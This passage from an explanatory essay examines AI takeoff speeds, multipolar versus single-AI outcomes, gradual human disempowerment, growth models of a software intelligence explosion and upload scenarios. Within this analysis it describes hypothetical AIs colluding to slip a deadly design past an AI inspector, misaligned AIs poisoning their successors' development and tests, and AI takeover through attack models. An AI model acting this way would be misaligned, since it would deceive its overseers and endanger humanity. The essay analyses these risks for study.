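The first part leads Cotton-Barratt and Ord to a surprising thought about neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom ranked as the most dangerous kind. They agree that it would be harder to understand and control. But an AI with an opaque design might also find it harder to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Some invented numbers show how this could outweigh the drawback:

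| | Chance of a fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear design** | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| **Opaque design** | 20% | 60% | 15% | 24% |

The opaque design is worse at either speed but slightly better overall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say only that we should "perhaps" prefer neuromorphic approaches. Their caution is sensible, because an AI can design better chips or run thousands of experiments on its successors without understanding its own wiring, so opacity may slow it down much less than the table assumes.

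A bigger doubt about the gradual case is that people may not use the extra time well. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and physicists at CERN later checked whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. Both projects had an obvious moment when the danger would begin, so it was natural to check first. A slow takeoff may have no such moment. Each model is only a little better than the last, which did no great harm, so after a few years people may rarely check an AI's work.

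Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If each of 20 new models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that even if the risk falls with each model, it may not fall fast enough to keep the total risk low. Suppose the first dangerous model carries a 10% risk. If the risk halves with each new model, the total never goes above about 19%, however many models follow. If it falls more slowly, to 5% for the second model, 3.3% for the third, 2.5% for the fourth and so on, the total reaches 26% after ten models and 53% after a thousand, and approaches 100% as more models follow.

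Competition may keep companies from building AI safely. Researchers call the extra cost of doing so the *alignment tax*. If the tax is 1% of a project's budget, most companies will probably pay it, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep their customers. If it means a hundred times as much computing and three more years of testing, a company that does this extra work will lose its market to one that doesn't. In a hard takeoff, only the leading project has to do the extra work, whereas in a slow takeoff with a dozen projects, nearly all of them have to keep doing it for years.

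Supporters reply that a slow takeoff would also have more accidents that are bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. These could lead to laws that make every company pay for safety precautions, so that careful companies are no longer at a disadvantage. This depends on the accidents happening early, having an obvious cause and frightening the governments that could pass such laws.

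### Whether rival AIs would hold one another in check

A slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, and companies would probably license their systems to many users. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore expect it to produce a multipolar outcome more often. They are not sure such outcomes are better overall, but they think power would stay closer to its present distribution for a while and a hidden fault in one AI would be less likely to ruin everything.

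The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a hundred, about ten should share humanity's values. Even the others might accept humans as junior partners in an alliance, as large states do with small ones.

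The thought experiment assumes that the AIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. In practice, developers hire from the same pool, read the same papers and train on much the same data. A flaw in the standard method may give all hundred AIs the same fault. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all hundred are on our side and a 90% chance that none are, so having many is no safer than having one. A balance among AIs works best when their makers use different methods, although, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit, this variety would make it harder to apply the same safety technique to all of them.

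Rivals might also cooperate at our expense. MIRI's list includes a world with 20 superintelligences, which Yudkowsky thinks would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In his example, an AI that wants only staples designs a machine, and an AI that wants only paperclips inspects it for danger. If each can verify the other's promises by reading its code, the designer can offer the inspector half the universe to let a deadly design through. Humans cannot join the deal because they cannot read the code well enough to know who will keep a promise. A merger can have a similar effect. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* notes that in AI 2027, a scenario of a race between an American and a Chinese project, either the American AI takes over alone or the two leading AIs combine.

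In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition often produces cooperation, because groups beat individuals, and that human kindness and anger at cheats evolved for this reason. When one party becomes too strong, he said, the others have a motive to unite against it, and being stronger than any one rival is far from being stronger than all of them together. But he expects this to work only if the AIs have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and have something to gain from trade.

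Those conditions help the AIs get along, but they protect people only if people also have power or something to trade. Millidge's argument is good evidence against the prediction that many AIs must end up in a war of all against all, but much weaker evidence that humans would do well among them. Experiments with groups of AI agents can test some of the conditions, though only in systems much weaker than the ones this debate is about.

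The AIs might instead fight each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war, even if many of the AIs wished us well. They accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single AI could be safer.

### Losing influence without a sudden event

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without any AI attacking them. They give two reasons that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People deliberately control these systems, through means such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people. They think the second reason is easier to overlook. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and by their figures labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government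 that let its workers starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army.

If AI can do nearly all the work, people's economic and political influence weaken together, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. For example, residents of a valley might object to a data centre that would use up their water, in a country where AI does 90% of paid work. They couldn't strike effectively because nobody would need their labour, and a boycott would hardly matter because they would have little to spend. They could still vote, but the government would get most of its revenue from AI companies and rely on AI for advice, and much of what the residents read about the dispute would also come from AI.

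Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions will be slower than one that doesn't, and students will stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have less and less say. In the worse outcome, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs in a booming economy. Making each AI obey its owner would not prevent either outcome.

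This is a serious objection to the gradual route because the supposed advantages contribute to the problem. People who have time to adapt can do so by handing over more decisions. Competition among many systems prevents one from dominating, but it also pushes people out.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues underrates resistance. In his view, it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but omits feedback that would slow it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without resisting. People act on what they expect. Just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, workers who expect to become unnecessary might organise while employers still need them.

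Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so a defence in one area would weaken as the others failed. Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but he does not show that the opposition would win, and he expects serious social conflict, which has its own dangers. Resistance would probably have to succeed fairly early in the takeoff, because a general strike is powerful when human labour makes up half of the economy but nearly pointless when it makes up a twentieth.

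### When a slow takeoff still has one winner

So far the argument has mostly treated "slow" and "many" as if they went together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein separate them in their work on what they call the *polarity problem*: whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their basic model has two AIs. The first tries to disable the second permanently, and the second tries to build a defence before that happens. The model uses four lengths of time:

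- *TT*, the takeoff time, which each AI needs before it can plan an attack or a defence
- *LT*, the lag between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's
- *AT*, the time needed to prepare and carry out an attack
- *DT*, the time needed to prepare a defence

The attack comes at *TT* + *AT* and the defence is ready at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The first AI wins if its attack comes sooner. Since *TT* appears on both sides it cancels out, which leaves

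*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

Two made-up cases show what this means:

| | Takeoff | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | 6 years | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | 7 months | One winner |
| **Fast takeoff** | 2 weeks | 3 days | 60 days | 20 days | 23 days | Both survive |

In the slow case, the first AI attacks four months before its rival finishes taking off. In the fast case, the rival has its defence ready on day 37, and the attack comes on day 74.

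Nobody knows the real values, but the model can turn guesses about them into probabilities. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, someone who is fairly confident that the lag will be months while attacks and defences take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. If instead the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with only modest uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3%.

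Takeoff speed makes no difference only if the other three times stay fixed, and speed may well affect them. A slow takeoff gives ideas more time to leak, which could shorten the lag. It may also mean that the first AI able to attack is weaker and needs longer to do it. The model also treats the second AI as helpless until its takeoff is complete. If Christiano is right about continuity, a rival four months from the end of a six-year takeoff would already be formidable, and so would the governments using it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the speed and shape of takeoff could matter if relative strength affected who wins. Their model shows that a slow takeoff does not guarantee a balance of power, but it probably understates how much one helps.

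Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider AIs that weigh up whether to attack at all. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, and so does one with many rivals, since it would have to beat all of them. That suggests encouraging more AI projects, but more projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to catch it in time. They are more confident about giving defenders a head start, for example with software that finds and repairs security holes automatically. This could protect AIs from each other and people from a hostile AI.

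### The case for one well-aligned leader

Some people who fear a hard takeoff still want a single AI to end up in charge. Bostrom coined the word *singleton* for a world with one dominant decision-maker. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reasons that two years after one project gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He concludes that making the first AI safe is not enough, because someone must also use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He believes that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do that.

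A balance among AIs that could end civilisation would have to hold for as long as they existed, so even a small annual risk would add up. Suppose 20 companies and states each have such an AI, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation by accident or on purpose. The combined risk is about 2% a year, which passes 5% in the third year and reaches 63% after fifty. If a single leader could remove the danger permanently, with a one-time 5% risk of proving unsafe, giving it control would be safer over any period longer than a few years.

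The conclusion depends mostly on the 95% figure, and people who doubt that figure reject the conclusion. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that alignment researchers' own work gives good reason to think the goal is impossible. If the chance of success is 10%, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, the 20 quarrelling AIs look much better for several decades. Millidge makes the related point that nothing can check a singleton, so any error in its values remains uncorrected.

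*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists the dangers of having many AIs and of having only one. In a world of many AIs, more people could obtain engineered diseases and powerful cyberweapons, and any of the AIs might attempt a takeover. In a world with one, a single set of values could become permanent, and ruthless people would compete for the top position. The paper also lists the danger Katzke and Futerman raised, that a rival state might go to war rather than lose the race.

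However, governments could produce a leader without a race by letting several AIs develop under inspection and later agreeing on one joint system with limited powers, such as the power to enforce a ban on certain weapons. This would keep some of the benefits of a gradual takeoff, because the parties could test the system and debate its instructions before giving it authority. It would also require the leading project to accept limits while it is still ahead.

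## Mathematical models of how fast AI could improve itself

The case for a gradual takeoff assumes that people have time to correct faults and that rivals have time to catch up. How much time they get depends partly on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress once AI does most of the research. Economists and AI researchers have adapted equations from economic growth theory to estimate this effect. Most of their models describe a software intelligence explosion and hold the stock of chips fixed, because better software can be used almost at once, while a new chip plant takes years to build.

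### The basic model

Let *S* stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *R* stand for all the research that anyone has done so far. The basic model links the two:

*S = R^r*

The exponent *r*, called the *returns to research effort*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research doubles efficiency twice, which is a fourfold gain.

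Now suppose that AI has taken over all the research. The workforce is then proportional to *S*, so research accumulates at a rate of *c* × *S*, where *c* depends on the number of chips. Each 1% increase in *R* raises *S* by *r*%, so the growth rate of *S* is *r* × *c* × *S* / *R*. Since *R* equals *S^(1/r)*, this becomes

growth rate of *S* = *r* × *c* × *S^(1 − 1/r)*

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as *S* rises. If *r* is 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows toward zero but never stops.

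Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The second doubling needs 1.59 times as much research, because the easy improvements have already been made, but the workforce is now twice as large. The second doubling therefore takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or 0.79, times as long, which is about 4.8 months. Each later doubling also takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 1.19 times as long even with twice the workforce.

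| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First doubling** | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Fifth doubling** | 12 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| **Tenth doubling** | 29 months | 6 months | 0.75 months |
| **All ten doublings** | 148 months | 60 months | 26 months |
| **Pace afterwards, compared with the start** | 0.18 times | the same | 10 times |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take a little over two years in the right-hand column and more than 12 in the left, although the two cases look much alike for the first few months. With *r* at 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after 29 months. Hardly anyone in the field thinks this would happen. Something missing from the equation has to slow the process before then.

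The model starts once AI can do all the research, and the research workforce could grow sharply at that point. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate its size in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI alone has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands employed at leading companies. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing to run than today's models, and it leaves no chips for the experiments these researchers would want to run.

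### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe *r* under full automation yet, so researchers infer it from the past. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI, does this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and took existing estimates of how fast the software in each subfield had improved. They then used Bayesian inference to find which values of *r* fitted both.

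The central values run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues infer from the central values of *r* that progress could speed up radically after full automation. They average *r* across the three subfields and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, another source's estimate of how fast software alone now improves training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so the pace is ten times today's after about a year and a half. They say this holds if *r* stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

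Their version of the model has a second parameter, λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It should normally be below 1, because people duplicate each other's work. The averaged figure is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, and hope that *r* is more reliable than the parameters behind it. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same *r* increases the time needed to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23. This flaw therefore does not change the conclusion much, but an error in *r* could reverse it.

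Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Efficiency data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each subfield, so they had to assume steady progress.

Other estimates fall in a similar range, but their agreement adds little confidence because they draw on the same source. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, uses a value of 1.25 for software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a central value of 0.83 for computer chess. Both figures go back to a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho, which several other studies also use. The survey found returns that might be high enough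 for runaway growth, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes its evidence as "not conclusive".

### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of *r*. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The main reason to think AI could overcome this is how quickly an automated workforce might grow. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to rise a hundredfold, but Chan and colleagues calculate that an automated workforce would grow that much in months or years if efficiency gains continued at their current pace. Whether its growth would keep accelerating depends on *r*.

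A more serious problem is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the number of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill accounted for this in a second estimate, using OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. Based on OpenAI's budget, they gave computing power two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, so research input grew roughly 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an *r* of around 0.96. Under this weighting, if the workforce grows but the number of chips doesn't, every estimate of *r* falls by a factor of three. A value of 1.9 drops to about 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

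Past software gains may also have depended on growth in computing power. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain it accounted for between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger, and a factor of only about 2.6 came from improvements that work equally well at any size. If that is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips could not expect software to keep improving as it has.

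A company might ease this problem by testing small systems to learn what works in large ones, as researchers already do to some extent, and better AI researchers might waste fewer experiments. An analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggests that extra researchers can make up for missing chips if experiments can stay small. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, extra researchers achieve very little without more chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion would then be impossible. Software that reduces the computing power needed for experiments doesn't remove the problem by itself, because it also reduces the amount needed for the largest training runs, and developers respond by training bigger systems.

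Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also lower *r* because of computing limits. But they adjust for later AIs being smarter as well as more numerous, and estimate a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Whether *r* is above or below 1 may therefore depend on how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth, and there is almost no data on that. Ho and Whitfill propose studying the effect of computing limits by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover, although only a few companies could afford to test the results at full scale.

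A shortage of training data would hurt some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI models get around this by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change a training program and see whether the result improves. It suits biology less well, because cells take time to grow and give noisy results. A software explosion might therefore produce superb programmers and AI researchers well before superb biologists.

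Work that AI can't do could also slow its self-improvement. Suppose AI handles 90% of research tasks instantly while people must still do the remaining 10%. If every task is essential and nothing can replace it, research goes at most ten times as fast, however many AIs there are. If better work on one task can partly make up for poor work on another, the limit is higher, at about 370 times with the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes.

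Tadepalli's model makes this kind of bottleneck part of the feedback loop. AI must learn to do a larger share of research tasks and also do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. To estimate how fast the share of tasks is growing, Tadepalli uses the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Given the spread of task lengths in that test, each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work left to people. This gives an *r* of 3.45 for the share of tasks, well above 1, but *r* for work per chip is only 1.07.

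Both figures are very uncertain, with ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 for the first and 0.45 to 2.52 for the second. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them, but he warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion. More usefully, work per chip was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that AI's inability to do certain tasks is not the most likely obstacle. But the model leaves out computing for experiments, so even this result concerns only part of the problem.

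Training time is the last of the main obstacles. A large training run can take three months or more, and even thousands of brilliant AI researchers can't use their improved successor until it is trained. They could keep upgrading the same model after its main training, or find ways to train the next one faster. No one knows how far either approach can go.

### Smooth growth or separate generations

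Like the basic model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assumes that AI already does all the research. They mainly ask whether *r* exceeds 1, and Tadepalli lists their range for *r* as 1 to 4. They treat improvement as smooth, with every gain feeding straight back into the workforce.

Davidson and Houlden added two features to the basic model. The first is an initial jump in speed when full automation arrives, with a range of 2 to 32 times and a median of 8. The second is a limit on how good software can get, between a million and ten million billion times better than at the start, with *r* falling as software approaches it. In their simulations, about 60% of runs fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% fit in more than ten years' worth. They call this a back-of-the-envelope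 calculation, but it shows that AI progress could be worrying even if growth isn't infinite, since AI that already matched top researchers would be far ahead of them after three years' worth of progress.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the assumption that improvement is smooth. An AI improves a design, and the company must train and test the new model before that model can start on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any given period. Each cycle raises efficiency by a finite amount, so efficiency can never become infinite, however large the increases are.

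Growth becomes infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. If computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. Eth and Davidson considered a similar case in which AI keeps shortening its own training runs, but did not assume this could continue forever. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusions also hold in a variant where some software progress goes into faster training. Ord agrees that training could become much faster, but expects training time to reach a minimum. He therefore thinks the most plausible explosion speeds up while the generation time falls, continues for a while at a fast but steady rate, and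 then levels off.

If the company in the earlier example can replace its AI workforce only once every three months, with *r* still at 1.5 and the same starting pace, the thousandfold gain arrives at month 36 instead of month 26, and efficiency never becomes infinite. But the jumps between models grow. The first new model is 1.3 times as efficient as the one before it, the model at month 36 is four times as efficient as its predecessor, and the next model improves on that one more than sixfold.

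The argument that weaker systems give people a chance to learn depends on how many of those systems there are. A minimum time between generations slows progress and gives people more months to respond, but if each generation also brings a bigger improvement than the last, there are fewer intermediate systems to learn from. A fault that would have shown up in a model twice as good as its predecessor might first appear in one six times as good.

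The smooth models also make an explosion look easier to detect than it is. In the basic model, rising growth rates mean that the process is heading to infinity. Ord gives a counterexample in which a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow extremely fast but never become infinite. Short-term measurements can therefore suggest that progress is accelerating without showing how far the acceleration will go. Close to the threshold of 1, they may not even show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, since Tadepalli's central figure of 1.07 is only 7% above it.

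Eth and Davidson's disagreement with Ord about infinity matters less for safety than it may seem to. Ord points out that a permanent tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year. That would be dangerous even if progress never accelerated again.

### How speed turns a lead into a gap

When AI improves faster, the same head start produces a larger gap in capability. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its AI is then 2^(0.25), or about 1.19, times as capable, a difference few people would notice. If both companies progress ten times as fast and the lead is still three months, the lead covers two and a half doublings, and the leader's AI is 2^(2.5), or about 5.7, times as capable.

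The gap between a leader and its rival can also grow while progress is speeding up. In the smooth example with *r* at 1.5, a leader that starts three months early is ahead by a factor of 1.4 when the rival starts. The rival follows exactly the same path three months later, but by the time the leader completes its ten doublings, at month 26, its lead has grown to a factor of 8.5. With *r* at 1 the factor would have stayed at 1.4, and with *r* at 0.8 it would have shrunk.

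Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence measures the lag between two AIs only in time. But these figures suggest that a three-month lag could matter much more late in a fast takeoff than it does now. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in this way.

However, the calculation assumes that the companies have equal resources. Suppose the rival in the last example has twice as many chips. If its research effort grows in proportion, its first doubling takes three months instead of six. It catches up with the leader three months after starting and then pulls ahead. A laggard with enough hardware can therefore overtake a leader with better software, at least if it already has the chips.

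The lead may not stay at three months either. If a rival learns through leaks, published work or hiring, and these stay as slow as they are today, the gap will widen as progress speeds up. But if the rival's own AI can work out what the leader did, copying may speed up too. At ten times today's pace, a lead that shrank from three months to nine days would again amount to a factor of only about 1.19. Nothing in the models suggests that copying would speed up as much as progress does, but a fast takeoff with several strong competitors is consistent with them.

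### What the equations leave out

None of these models includes the goals of the AIs doing the research. A thousand copies of a careful person and a thousand AIs secretly pursuing their own goals add the same amount to *S* if they do the same research. Uploads could in principle form a similar loop by improving the software that runs them, and the equations would not show whether their makers had copied the right person. The value of *r* is therefore not evidence of whether AI will be hostile or safe.

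An AI's motives could still affect every later step. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AIs might "poison" the development of their successors. In a slow process run by people, a misaligned model might be one failed product among many, but in an automated loop it could help design the next model, write its tests and decide whether it passed. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the skill to check it.

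Safety work appears in the equations only as something that uses up time or researchers. In the example with *r* at 1.5, a company that assigns a fifth of its AI workforce to safety takes 33 months to complete the ten doublings instead of 26. That seems a modest delay if the work makes the later models much safer, but a rival that does no safety work would finish seven months sooner.

AI could speed up safety research too, so faster progress need not outpace protection in every field. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep up with each other in computer security, where both are largely software. They expect more trouble in biology. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. The equations don't represent this difference because they model only how fast software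 improves.

Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system or make sure it is safe. If the company in the example stopped for a month of checks after every doubling, the ten doublings would take 36 months instead of 26. The first doubling would take six months of research and one month of checks. By the tenth, the checks would take longer than the research.

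## Scenario studies of a world with uploaded minds

Scenario studies of a world with uploads consider who does the research, who owns the computers and what the workers want, all of which growth equations leave out. The studies assume that engineers can copy brains, then use economics, military strategy and computer security to work out what would follow.

A scenario study can show that an assumption has a surprising consequence, or that two hopes cannot both come true. It gives no evidence that the assumptions are correct, and adding detail makes a scenario less likely even as it makes it more convincing. If a scenario has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Hanson put the chance of the exact scenario in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an upload economy, at much less than one in a thousand. He still expected his analysis to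 be useful in at least 30% of futures where his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures, according to a passage quoted in Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*.

Sandberg suggests asking which small changes to the assumptions would radically change the outcome. Changing the order in which three technologies mature may have such an effect on the safety of uploads.

### Which technology arrives last

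To make an upload, engineers need a scanner that records a brain in enough detail, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. The first upload has to wait for whichever arrives last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible histories, drawing each technology's arrival date at random from distributions based largely on his own guesses. Computing power came last in 56% of the histories, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

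If computing power is the last requirement for uploading to be met, engineers will already have emulated smaller animals, so people will have plenty of warning. The first upload will also be expensive. Sandberg gave each project a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and in these cases the first upload will cost the project's whole budget.

If neuroscience is the last technology to mature, the breakthrough may follow years in which the field seemed stuck while computers kept improving. In the most typical simulations of this case, $1 million can run up to 1,000 uploads as soon as the technology works. In the most extreme, it can run billions or more, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those results. If scanning matures last, the hardware overhang can be just as large, and many uploads may be copies of the same few people.

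The percentages are sensitive to the input data. When Sandberg used older data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of the simulations and computing power in only 32%. The model is therefore better evidence about what would follow from each order of arrival than about which order to expect.

### One upload or 10,000

Suppose that computing power comes last, that the first upload needs a $1 billion computer to run at human speed, and that the price of computing halves every two years.

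| Years after the first upload | Uploads on a new $1 billion computer | Computer cost per upload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion |
| 10 | 32 | $31 million |
| 20 | 1,024 | $1 million |
| 27 | 11,600 | $86,000 |

Sandberg thinks uploads start to compete economically with biological people at roughly $1 million each. In this example, reaching that price takes 20 years. During that time, courts could decide whether an upload can own property, and psychologists could find out whether copies stay sane.

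Now suppose that neuroscience comes last, and that by then a $1 billion computer can run 10,000 uploads. Each costs $100,000, a tenth of the price at which it could compete with a person. In the first week the copies do about 190 years of work, compared with one week for the single upload in the other case. The owner could also run 100 copies at 100 times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an upload running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Ten thousand extra workers would hardly matter to the world economy, but if they were all copies of a leading chip designer or hacker, they could transform a single field within months.

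Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is broadly safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. In a blog post, *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson agrees that the transition is least disruptive if computing power matures last, and he thinks it is most disruptive if brain-cell modelling matures last. He would therefore hurry cell modelling most, hurry scanning less and, if anything, delay improvements in computers.

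Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more uploads would then exist at the start. Scans of many people could accumulate before anyone knew how to run them, making it harder for copies of one person to dominate. But this could also leave neuroscience as the last obstacle, which is the case Hanson fears most. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if scanning matures first, neuroscience second and computing power last, and that order becomes less likely each year that computers improve faster than brain science.

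### Stolen computers and open research

Anyone who can steal an upload's file and a computer to run it on can steal a workforce. Eckersley and Sandberg think much of the danger depends on how easy such theft is. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but think uploads are more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal.

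For example, suppose criminals steal the file of a gifted hacker and run one copy on a computer they have broken into. Each copy breaks into one more suitable computer a week and starts another copy there. After 14 weeks there are more than 16,000 copies, without anyone having built a new chip. Theft on this scale would be a hard takeoff. Such theft is less of a threat while each upload needs a billion-dollar machine, because few such machines exist and their owners can afford to guard them.

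Attackers have historically had significant structural advantages in cyberspace, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS. AI may change this, but experts disagree about which side it will help. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, allow that some well-equipped companies may be able to prove mathematically that their software is secure, but they think most organisations are in a much worse position, with old software and too few security staff. Property rights in computing time might therefore hold in the largest data centres and fail almost everywhere else. That could be enough at first, but not once an ordinary office computer can run an upload.

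Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depends on computer security. If owners can protect the computers that run uploads, they think open technology would be safer, presumably because many groups could use it and none would have a monopoly. If computers are deeply insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since thieves would already have the software to run any uploads they stole. They give some arguments for the more hopeful view and tentatively favour open research and free software.

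### Hanson's upload economy

*The Age of Em* describes a world in which uploads arrive before any other AI can replace human workers. Wages then fall because uploads can be copied. Suppose a biological accountant earns $40 an hour, and the computer needed to run an equally skilled upload rents for $2. Each copy at first earns its owner a profit of $38 an hour, so owners keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $2. An upload can live on that because computing is nearly all it needs, but a biological accountant would need other income, such as dividends from the companies that own the computers.

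Copying also removes a limit on growth. At present a country can build an office faster than it can raise and train the people to work in it. In Hanson's economy, a new computer can run a copy of a trained worker as soon as the factory delivers it. Sandberg calls such copyable capital "economic plutonium". He thinks many of Hanson's details are debatable, but that the case for radical growth is fairly robust whatever upload society is like, and that it applies to other AI too.

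Hanson's estimates of how quickly such an economy would double range from weeks to months. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year and about 17 million-fold in the two years it might take to pass a law. Limits on mining, manufacturing and power generation would probably prevent growth on that scale. In most of Sandberg's simulations, the first uploads use far more energy than a biological brain, and in some, a single upload uses more electricity than the whole world produced when he wrote. But even if the economy doubled only once a year, governments would have little time to adapt.

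This transformation would be fast and have many participants, but Hanson warns in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* that civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a "central power grab" during the transition.

### Groups of copies that accept deletion

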